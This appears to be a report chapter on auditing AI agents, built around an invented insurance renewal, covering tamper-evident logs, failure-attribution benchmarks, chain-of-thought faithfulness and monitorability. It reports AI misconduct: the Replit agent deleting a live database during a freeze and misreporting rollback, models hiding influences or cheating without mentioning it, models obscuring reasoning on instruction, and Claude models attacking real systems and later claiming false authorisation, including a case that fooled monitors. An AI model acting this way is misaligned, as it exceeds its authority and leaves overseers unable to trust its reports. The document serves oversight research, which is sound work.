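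Checking the rule that the new policy must keep the flood cover requires knowing whether the old policy covered floods and whether the new one does. The rule is decidable only if someone can recover both facts from the log. If the log holds the request, the old policy, the prices, the payment and ten thousand other events, but nothing about the new policy's cover, the result is ⊥ (undecidable).

The proof is short because the definition of "decidable" already contains most of the argument. A second argument shows why the definition makes sense. Two renewals could match in everything the log records but differ in whether the £362 policy covers floods. Because their logs would be identical, any person or program working from the log alone must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them. Adding entries to the log helps only if they differ between the two renewals.

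A field is "required" only if the case at hand can't be decided without it. If the rule is "flood cover kept and price at most £400", a payment of £420 proves a violation even when the flood field is missing. A result of ⊥ means only that the log is not enough to decide the case, and an investigator who has the policy number could still ask the insurer for the wording.

In the invented trace, entry 2 contains the full policy documents, so a person could answer the question by reading them, but a program would need a reliable flood field. Nian and colleagues restrict their framework to rules that a program can check, which excludes vaguer rules such as "choose the policy that best fits this customer".

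### Can operators keep such records?

*Auditable Agents* provides some useful evidence, but all of it comes from tools its authors built, and they have not yet carried out the whole process, from logging to verdict, on a deployed system.

A scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of these critical, and 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. A system with such flaws probably won't produce trustworthy records, but the scan didn't examine any records, so it is only indirect evidence about auditing. The count may also be inflated. Only 134 of the 617 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. A later version of the scanner produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and automatic triage marked 615 of them as likely false alarms.

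The results on delay are more persuasive. A program called Aegis examines each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review, and writes a signed record. In a test of 1,000 calls, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so the insurance customer would not notice the delay. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless calls. Its records show which component made a call but only part of the chain of delegation behind it.

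The remaining experiments concern text that several agents wrote together and whose logs are missing. Implicit execution tracing, which must be set up beforehand, leaves a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words that an auditor with the right key can later detect. In teams of four to six agents, it assigned 82 to 87 percent of tokens to the right agent. The segments it recovered overlapped the true ones by 81 to 84 percent, and the similarity between their order and the original order was 0.91 to 0.95. When a harsher test removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution was 21.5 to 24.5 percent, compared with at most 4.2 percent for other methods.

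This would be of little help to the insurance investigator, because the method estimates who wrote a surviving text and can't supply a flood field that nobody recorded.

### What a hash chain detects

*Auditable Agents* defines four levels of protection for records. At level 0, someone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, the store accepts only additions, so nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 links the entries in a hash chain. Level 3 adds digital signatures, so outsiders can verify the record without relying on the system that produced it.

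A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint also depends on the one before it. A toy version needs only arithmetic. Write the customer's request as 4001, meaning a limit of £400 followed by 1 for "flood cover required". Write the chosen policy as 3620, meaning £362 followed by 0 for "no flood cover", and the payment as 362. To get each fingerprint, multiply the previous one by 7, add the entry, and take the remainder after dividing by 101. Starting from 0:

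- h1 = 4001 mod 101 = 62
- h2 = (7 × 62 + 3620) mod 101 = 14
- h3 = (7 × 14 + 362) mod 101 = 56

After the complaint, someone at the operator changes 4001 to 4000, so that the customer seems never to have asked for flood cover. The first fingerprint should now be 61, but the log still holds 62, so the check fails. To hide the change, the person has to recompute the whole chain, which becomes 61, 7, 7. The new chain passes the check, so only someone who already holds the old final fingerprint, 56, can detect the change.

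The operator should therefore send each final fingerprint to an outsider, such as the customer, an auditor or a public ledger. The outsider's copy also reveals a missing last entry, which the chain alone would not, because the first two entries form a valid chain by themselves. The toy function has only 101 possible fingerprints, but real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has so many that nobody can feasibly find a false entry to match a given one.

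Signatures don't solve the problem if they are made by an operator who holds the signing key and can sign the altered chain too. Shah and Kathrotia exclude an operator who can rewrite the store from their threat model. A mandate that the customer signed before the run would protect better against this edit.

A chain also can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If faulty code misread the policy and recorded 3621, the chain would preserve the mistake. It can't reveal an event that was never logged either, so an operator that doesn't record its system prompt can produce an intact chain with no trace of the partner instruction. Signing an old log has a similar limit, because the signature can reveal only changes made after signing.

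Storage is rarely a problem for text records. Shah and Kathrotia use 512 bytes per event as an illustration, and at that size a run with a thousand recorded transfers takes about half a megabyte. Full screenshots would take hundreds of megabytes or more.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Someone still has to read the trace and find the responsible step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents worked together. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. The best of the first automated methods named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right step in only 14.2 percent.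 In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the best model scored 11 percent at finding errors in 148 annotated traces.

Methods have improved since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps relied on earlier results, then traces a failure back along those links. It finds the exact step in 52.7 percent of Who&When runs and comes within three steps in 71.7 percent. On 300 text runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it reaches 80.3 percent.

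The higher figure is due in large part to the benchmark. *ReCast* (2026) describes how the makers of Who&When Pro injected one error into each successful run and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. This makes the labels reliable, but planted errors can be easier to spot than natural ones. When shown the whole log and asked for the faulty step, the same model scored 17.9 percent on Who&When and 69.7 percent on the Pro runs.

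Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested a simple word-based classifier that reads each step in isolation. In the two of Who&When Pro's eight text systems that record the agent's reasoning, it picked out the planted error in 95 to 100 percent of runs, so a high score on those systems doesn't require comparing steps. Models trained on one system's labels scored nearly 100 percent, then lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning text after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points, so the DeFA result may not depend on the same shortcut. Even so, the 52.7 percent on natural failures is the better guide to a real investigation.

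Poor logs account for part of the difficulty. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably resolve at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases, because the logs record what each agent wrote but not what it received. They collected 220 failed runs with complete traces. An AI investigator found the exact step where the run went wrong in 30 percent of them, but in only 17 percent without the inputs and the descriptions of the system. Similarly, if an insurance log lacked entry 4, nobody could tell whether an exclusion had been cut from the input or misjudged.

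*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested which recorded fields are needed to find where a failure began. Zhu and Pu planted a wrong reference early in a simulated workflow that caused a failure several steps later. Given the full trace, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named the origin in 97.2 percent of cases. Given only generic fields from OpenTelemetry, a widely used logging standard, all five models tested still noticed nearly every failure, but none found the origin more than 0.5 percent of the time. Hiding only the content of the decisions reduced the rate of finding the origin to zero. The planted faults were tidy and artificial, and on the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected, the same models found the decisive step in only 10 to 24 percent of cases, even with full traces.

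Zhu and Pu also made pairs of traces that were identical in every visible field but had different causes. The correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient, and the instructions allowed that answer. Claude Opus 5 still named a single cause in 12.5 percent of the more detailed cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. An operator that asks a model to diagnose the renewal could easily get a confident choice between (b) and (c) that the trace doesn't support.

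People also disagree, partly because "the responsible step" has no single definition. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake, whereas Chen and colleagues blame a later checker if catching the mistake was its job. If the insurance pipeline had contained a flood check that failed, the responsible step would be the code that cut the exclusion under the first definition and the check under the second.

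Most of these benchmarks start with a run that is known to have failed. Zhu and Pu also included runs without faults, but a final check in their workflow flagged each fault. Perhaps nobody would open the trace of the insurance run until the house flooded, because the run ended with a successful payment and a cheerful message.

### Why a rerun may come out differently

An investigator could try to separate (b) from (c) by removing the partner instruction and rerunning the decision, but the result may change for unrelated reasons.

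Many services use sampling, which adds randomness when the model picks each word, but turning it off doesn't always make the output repeatable. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The order matters because computers round as they go. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A difference that small can change which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and every later word may then differ.

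The model developer may also have replaced the model, and the insurers will have changed their prices and web pages. A rerun therefore has to use stored copies of the inputs, which may be incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of servers that kept internal state from an abandoned attempt. This state changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text.

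Repeating the decision many times is more informative than repeating it once. Suppose again that the model picks the partner in 83 of 100 runs with the instruction and in 50 of 100 without it. The instruction clearly influences the model. But if it never pushes the model away from the partner, about 50 of those 83 purchases would have happened anyway. The chance that the instruction caused this customer's purchase is then 33/83, or about 40 percent. These results are a strong reason to delete the instruction, but fairly weak proof that it is why this customer has no flood cover.

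The investigator can test for (b) similarly, by moving the exclusion to the top of the prompt and counting how often the model still buys the policy. In Chen and colleagues' work, rerunning from suspect steps raised accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr. The public account comes largely from Lemkin's posts and screenshots and the replies of Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad.

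On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) reported that in the screenshots the agent wrote that it had disregarded an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Masad answered on 20 July that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones.

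The verdict's action s is well supported, because the customer and the company both describe it. The finding ν, that the agent broke an instruction, rests on one side's screenshots on social media, whose integrity σ is level 0. For r, Masad's statement points to a fault in the operator's design, since an agent doing development work could reach live data. The screenshots don't show why the model issued the command. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's reply that it "panicked instead of thinking", but a model can generate such a sentence whatever the cause.

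Other replies from the agent were wrong. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data. A post reproduced by LatestLY confirms that "the rollback did work". But an AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss.

Recovering lost data can destroy evidence. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback as covering "any database changes and AI conversation context". Unless the company keeps a separate copy, restoring the data could remove the conversation that explains the loss. Shah and Kathrotia recommend a separate audit store that the agent can't modify, partly because a rollback truncates the session history. An investigator would also need the exact command, the agent's permissions at that moment, and the full prompt,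 to check whether it still included the instruction about the freeze.

### Full logs and privacy

A complete trace of the renewal contains the customer's address, details of the home and perhaps past claims. Keeping it creates another copy that thieves could steal and staff could read. European data protection law requires companies to hold no more personal data than they need for their purpose. Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but concede that they haven't established which of these leaves enough evidence for an audit. Blanket redaction probably leaves too little, because when Zhu and Pu blanked out the inputs, outputs and tool data, no model found the origin of a fault more than 0.5 percent of the time.

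Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping fingerprints of sensitive identifiers in the audit log and the full text in an encrypted store with restricted access. The fingerprints need a secret key. Without one, anyone could compute a fingerprint for each of the UK's postcodes, of which fewer than two million are in use, and look for a match. If the hash chain covers only fingerprints, the operator can later delete the text without breaking the chain. The operator then permanently loses the content, and the fingerprint can only confirm a copy that someone else has kept. This approach works poorly for screenshots, which the operator may have to crop or blur before storing.

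Not every agent needs this much record-keeping. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that books meetings, but wants proper records once an agent spends money, commits a business or advises a customer. The insurance assistant clearly needs proper records. Its operator should keep the evidence for at least the life of the policy, even if the law sets a shorter minimum, because the customer may not discover the exclusion until a flood eleven months later.

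Much of the useful evidence isn't personal. Two yes-or-no fields are enough to show whether the renewal kept the flood cover, and neither includes the address. The evidence for (a) is an insurer's policy document and a shortened copy of it, and for (c) it is the operator's system prompt. An operator may want to keep that prompt from competitors, but it doesn't need to delete it to protect its customers' privacy.

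## Does the model's written reasoning explain what it did?

Entry 5 of the invented trace holds the model's complete reply, which may include several paragraphs of reasoning about the six quotes. An investigator would probably read those paragraphs first, because they are in plain English and are about the model's choice, the one step that logs of the operator's code can't record. How much they explain that choice depends on when the model wrote them and whether it needed them to choose.

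### Reasoning, summary and explanation

Three different texts can look like the model's account of the renewal.

A model writes its reasoning before its choice. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If the model writes "policy 4 has no flood cover, so rule it out", that sentence becomes part of the input for everything that follows. The reasoning can therefore affect the choice, but there is no guarantee that it did.

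Users mostly see a summary, possibly written by another model, of the model's written reasoning. Developers may withhold the original because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out (Davies and Bearman, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, 2026). When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, up to 80 percent of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated tasks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An insurance operator that rents its model could therefore log everything it receives and still have none of the reasoning.

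The customer might also ask afterwards, "Why did you drop my flood cover?" The model then writes a new explanation, which can't have influenced the earlier purchase. The model may just be inferring a likely reason from the record, as an outsider would. The Replit agent's remark that it "panicked" was an explanation of this sort.

### Why a model has to write out a long plan

Fabien Roger's 2023 Translucent Thoughts hypotheses give a reason to expect reasoning text to be informative, at least about hard tasks. They concern the first AI systems that could automate all cognitive work. The hypotheses are that language models will do the planning in these systems, that such a model can't work out a plan to defeat humanity in the computation it does to produce a single token, and that it will instead solve complex tasks by writing intermediate results in a human language such as English. If all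 three hypotheses are true, a model would have to use human-readable text to work out a catastrophic plan.

The argument rests on how the models compute. A model passes its data through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the result of the one below. With 100 layers, it can take about 100 steps in sequence before it produces a token. Each layer does a great deal of work in parallel, but it can't use a result that doesn't exist yet. Once the model has written a token, it can read that token back in at the bottom of the stack and continue from there. Over 1,000 tokens, the longest possible chain is about

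100 layers × 1,000 tokens = 100,000 steps

The model can also use internal results from earlier tokens, but each layer can use only results from the layers below it. A 100-layer model can therefore take at most 100 steps in sequence this way, and any longer chain has to go through written tokens. Roger assumed that models would have fewer than 2,000 layers and that a plan to defeat humanity would take more than 2,000 steps in sequence. A 100-layer model would need at least 20 tokens for 2,000 steps.

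Roger put the chance that the hypotheses are true at around 20 percent, assuming general AI arrives before 2030, and described several ways they could fail. Systems that learn to plan without any text might overtake language models. Training by trial and reward could push models into a denser private language, or developers might find designs that carry internal numbers forward instead of words. A model might also learn a shortcut that has the same effect as a long plan. Even ordinary English can carry information that human readers miss.

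Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to write long reasoning before they answer, which fits the hypothesis about written intermediate results. The same training seems to be making the text harder to read. Davies and Bearman cite research in which leading models used words in ways unnatural to human readers, and an OpenAI incident report with plain-language "translations" beside its agents' reasoning. AISI found that people could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but that it was more compressed than earlier models' reasoning and contained more phrases with no clear meaning.

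Roger's argument applies to long plans, not to a task as short as an insurance renewal. Comparing six prices and noticing an exclusion probably takes far fewer than 100 sequential steps, so a model could choose the £362 policy before writing anything about it. An invented explanation matters a good deal to the insurance customer, even when the task is easy. Roger accepted that models would invent explanations for easy tasks, but thought this didn't matter because the danger lay in the hard ones.

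### Designs that need less writing

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of how much a system can work out between readable points, which they called opaque serial depth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has since defined a version that companies could report. It treats the computation as a network of tiny operations, each of which combines two numbers, and marks the points where the model outputs ordinary text. The depth is the length of the longest path that avoids every marked point. For a standard model it is roughly

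layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

with both logarithms rounded up. Width is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each token. Take an invented model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and room for 131,072 tokens of text (2¹⁷). Its depth is 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. This is more than 100 because the measure counts the small operations inside each layer.

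| Design of the invented model | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard, however much reasoning it writes | 8,600 |
| Looped: data go through the layers four times per token | 34,400 |
| Latent: 1,000 internal steps in a row without words | 8,600,000 |

Redwood Research found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown little in recent years. The latent design is so far mainly a research idea. Hao and colleagues at Meta (2024) built a latent model called Coconut, which feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of a word. On school mathematics problems it needed about 8 passes through the model instead of 25, but got fewer answers right. Needing fewer passes gives developers a commercial reason to try the design again.

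The measure is useful because anyone who knows a model's design can calculate it before training starts. However, it gives only an upper limit on how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down, not the amount it actually does. It also counts text as readable even if later training has garbled it.

Astra may have greater depth. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that it uses a looped design, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics problems without letting it write out its reasoning. It solved half of the problems that take people about 31 minutes. The equivalent figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was under 4 minutes. AISI warned that the 31-minute figure may be too high if the training data included some of the problems. OpenAI has no plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but a model that can solve such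 problems without written reasoning needs to write less of its reasoning down.

Models may come to need less written reasoning even without a new design. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models which predict text better after their first stage of training can also do more without written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collected evidence from several sources that supports the same conclusion. Since better prediction is the goal of that stage, developers can't easily avoid this side effect.

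### Do models mention what influenced them?

To test whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer, researchers change one thing in the input, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the reasoning mentions what they changed. They use this indirect test because they can't look up the model's true reason and compare it with the stated one.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, reports a version of this test. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

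Both models are old now, and an exam question with a planted hint is not much like a purchase. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, came closer to one by testing seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their software suggested factors that might matter, such as an applicant's religion or how formally they wrote. For each factor it produced two versions of every application, one with the factor strengthened and one with it weakened or removed. Let D⁺ be the number of applications that the model accepted only in the strengthened version and D⁻ the number it accepted only in the other. With N applications, the effect of the factor is

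Δ = (D⁺ − D⁻) / N

The researchers counted a factor as a hidden bias if D⁺ and D⁻ differed by more than chance would explain and the model cited the factor in at most 30 percent of the cases where its decision flipped. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant also counted as citing it.

Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning for the rejection, the model treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem, but when it approved the other application, it reasoned that a good credit record outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, the approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for minority religions, or about 92 extra approvals. The model cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

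This is the closest published parallel to the misjudged exclusion. The model had all the facts and wrote a sensible argument, and a reader of either argument alone would have found nothing wrong. But the effects were small, mostly around 3 to 5 percentage points in the hiring test. Models also often cited the factors that influenced their decisions. Of the factor-model combinations that did not qualify as hidden biases, 83 percent failed to qualify because the model had cited the factor.

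The written reasoning of newer models can still omit what influenced their answers. OpenAI's system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on tests where researchers added something to the input that might sway the answer. In two sets of tests, one on health questions and one on destructive actions, the addition shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. On the health questions, though, Astra's final answers cited the addition more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. An investigator should therefore read the final answer as well as the reasoning, since the answer may mention an influence that the reasoning leaves out.

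Tests with planted influences detect only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model has in effect settled on an answer before it writes a justification. Davies and Bearman describe two others. In the first, writing gives the model extra steps it needs, but the words don't reflect what it is computing. Researchers test for this by altering or deleting parts of the reasoning and checking whether the answer gets worse. In the second, the choice or order of words carries a hidden code, so the model performs worse when the text is reworded without changing its meaning. None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports tests for all three kinds.

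Some of the evidence is encouraging. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's own audits keep finding unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. They also cite an outside evaluation of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, who found that models' explanations of themselves help people predict what the models will do. Explanations can help with prediction even when they are incomplete.

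### Can a reader catch a particular behaviour?

Monitorability is a more modest property than faithfulness. It is the degree to which a reader, either a person or another model, can detect a given behaviour from the text. Suppose the insurance model writes, "Six long documents, I'll go by price." This may not be the full reason for its choice, so the text may not be entirely faithful, but it is monitorable for skipped checks because a reader can tell that the model had not checked the cover. A perfectly faithful text of 40,000 words might be too long to monitor for a reader who had only a minute.

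In 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built a suite of tests for monitorability. One model performs a task, and a second model reads the record and answers a question about it, such as whether a hint changed the first model's answer. The second model's score is the share of real cases it flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases it doesn't flag. If it flags 80 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and if it flags everything, it scores zero.

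In that suite, readers who saw the reasoning did much better than readers who saw only the actions, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Astra's reasoning scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the drop to shorter reasoning texts, which often omitted or weakened the evidence and were more often empty or nearly empty. However, Astra's actions alone were easier to judge than its predecessor's.

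A related worry is that a model may be able to control its written reasoning when told to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' inability to do this as a safeguard. The safeguard looked much weaker six months later, when researchers gave models exam questions along with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to avoid certain words. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. When one prompt told Astra to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly.

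The operator of an insurance assistant could easily add a line to the system prompt telling the model not to discuss commissions in its reasoning, and a model like Astra might follow that instruction. An investigator who found the line in entry 4 would know not to rely on the reasoning.

The trend isn't uniform across companies. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic reported a slight increase in this kind of control for Claude Mythos 5.1, while Google DeepMind found no increase for Gemini 4 Argon after accounting for the length of the reasoning. Still, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) concludes from the institute's testing that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

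### What training does, and the case for keeping reasoning readable

Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning is the most direct way to make that reasoning unreliable as an explanation. In experiments by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025, a model that lost reward for writing about cheating on coding tasks learned to cheat without writing about it. A company that penalised its assistant for writing "the partner pays us more" could get the same result.

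Rewarding only correct answers avoids that pressure, but it doesn't produce full disclosure either. In Anthropic's 2025 study, such training at first made the model more likely to mention hints, but the rate stopped rising at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder set. According to OpenAI's November study, reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Astra's control grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning, and is still looking for the cause.

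Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. However, reasoning can predict an output well without revealing its cause. For example, "I'll take the £362 policy" would perfectly predict the purchase without explaining why the model chose that policy.

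Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for preserving the ability to monitor models through their written reasoning, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They accept that this method will miss some misbehaviour, as every other known form of oversight does. But they consider it promising and possibly fragile, so they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. When Astra appeared, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored the 2025 paper.

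A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable may fall behind its rivals in speed or ability. Davies and Bearman want companies to publish a common set of measurements, partly so that each can see whether the others are also keeping reasoning readable. They concede that publicity may not be enough, since OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew considerable criticism and released the model anyway. OpenAI answers that it relies mainly on the model behaving well, and that other methods, such as monitoring a model's internal activity, could partly replace reading its reasoning. It also says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit, which it has not published, unless it has new ways of showing that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

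There is a good case for preserving readable reasoning in consumer software, but it is less pressing than in research on dangerous behaviour. An operator can catch a missing flood clause by checking the policy. Readable reasoning is more valuable when the action looks normal and only the motive is in doubt, as with the partner instruction.

### How Anthropic read its models' reasoning after the intrusions

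In 2026 Anthropic had to explain, partly from its Claude models' written reasoning, the harm the models had done by breaking into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July. It described them as closer to operational failures, and said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. The main evidence was that the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have drawn firm conclusions about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness and biased reasoning,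 meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

The strongest evidence of bias concerns Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence the original had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original had clearly labelled only about 1 percent that way in its reasoning. Part of this gap may come from the method, since the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original. Even without being asked, though, the original attributed 72 percent of the evidence to the simulation in its reasoning.

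The researchers also reran parts of the incidents with edited records, to see which changes affected the models' actions.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the systems were real | At one decision point, it wrote that they might be real in 88% of reruns instead of about 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Stated outright that a system was on the public internet | It dropped its original route every time, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
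| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It backed off in every rerun, compared with 5.5% without the change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added evidence that the target was an established business | It engaged with the target in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without the change |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a notice that access was not permitted | It engaged in 23% of reruns, mostly just to read |

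The written reasoning explained some models' behaviour better than others'. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was real but within the exercise, and its behaviour did depend on permission rather than on whether the target was real, so its stated reason was a fairly good guide. For the internal research model, changing one sentence of the reasoning changed what the model did, so the text was clearly part of the cause. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but editing its reasoning to weaken that belief hardly affected its actions. An investigator with only the three original transcripts could not have reliably told which one to trust.

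Asking the models to explain themselves afterwards was even less reliable. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of its answers, and in 27 percent when the researchers described the question as a private note. Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation in 75 percent of samples, but when the researchers asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had none. If an insurance customer asks the assistant why it dropped the flood cover, the answer will probably depend on how the question is worded.

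Anthropic's conclusion that the models' stated beliefs fit the evidence poorly seems well established. It is much less clear whether any model was in some sense insincere. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and it calls the results from tools that read internal states only weakly suggestive. The reruns used edited records and simulated responses, and models did much of the grading. Anthropic was also investigating its own product, though it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, wide access for a separate investigation.

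Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated.

### If the reasoning never mentions floods

Suppose the trace shows that the flood exclusion was in the insurance model's prompt. The operator's code therefore didn't cut it, so the investigator checks the reasoning text in entry 5 for signs that the model misjudged the exclusion, which is cause (b).

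The most helpful text would be something like "Policy 4 excludes flood damage, but the customer mainly wants to save money." It would show that the model had registered the exclusion, and suggest that it had treated an instruction as a preference. The investigator could test this by rewriting the request as "never buy a policy without flood cover" and running the decision a hundred times. If the model then stopped buying the £362 policy, the result would support that explanation. Without the experiment, the sentence could still be a justification for a choice with some other cause, as the remarks about debt were in the loan applications.

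Now suppose the text says only "Policy 4 is the cheapest and is under the limit." The model may have missed the exclusion, or it may have detected it and given it little weight without mentioning it. The model can make a choice this simple without written steps, so we have no reason to expect the text to include every consideration.

If the prompt contained the partner instruction, the model's silence about it doesn't rule out its influence either. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking it equally likely that the instruction did or didn't influence the choice. The investigator also assumes that the model would mention the instruction 25 percent of the time if it had an influence, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints, and never if it didn't. Silence then changes the odds of influence from 1:1 to 0.75:1, which lowers the probability from 50 percent to about 43 percent. If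 the model disclosed such influences 90 percent of the time, silence would lower the probability to about 9 percent. No operator currently has a measured disclosure rate for its own product, because measuring one would mean adapting the tests of Arcuschin and colleagues to insurance renewals.

The operator can make the model's output more useful by asking for statements that code can check. For example, the prompt can require the model to state whether each policy covers floods and quote the relevant clause before choosing. Code can then confirm that the quotation appears in the insurer's document, and stop the purchase if the model has stated that the chosen policy doesn't cover floods. These checks work even if the quoted clause didn't influence the model's choice.

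## Can researchers read the decision inside the model?

The insurance model converted the prompt in entry 4 into numbers, passed them through its layers and converted the result into the reply in entry 5. Researchers with access to those numbers can extract some information that the model never wrote down, but nobody can yet use them to fully explain why the model chose the £362 policy. Whether the model misjudged the exclusion, cause (b), is a narrower question, and existing methods could answer much of it.

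### What there is to read

A model's parameters stay the same for every customer once training ends. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each prompt, so any internal trace of this decision must be in the activations. For each token, a layer receives a long list of numbers, updates it and passes it on. A model with 100 layers and 8,192 numbers per token produces 819,200 activations for each token, or about 25 billion for a 30,000-token prompt that contains six shortened policies.

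Researchers look for meaning in single neurons and in directions. A neuron is one unit inside a layer. When it activates, it adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the list, scaled by how strongly it activates. A direction is a weighted sum of many numbers in the list, and this sum rises when some concept is present. A model might have a direction for "this policy excludes floods" spread across thousands of numbers, none of which means much alone.

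### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from the activations whether a concept is present. The simplest kind computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

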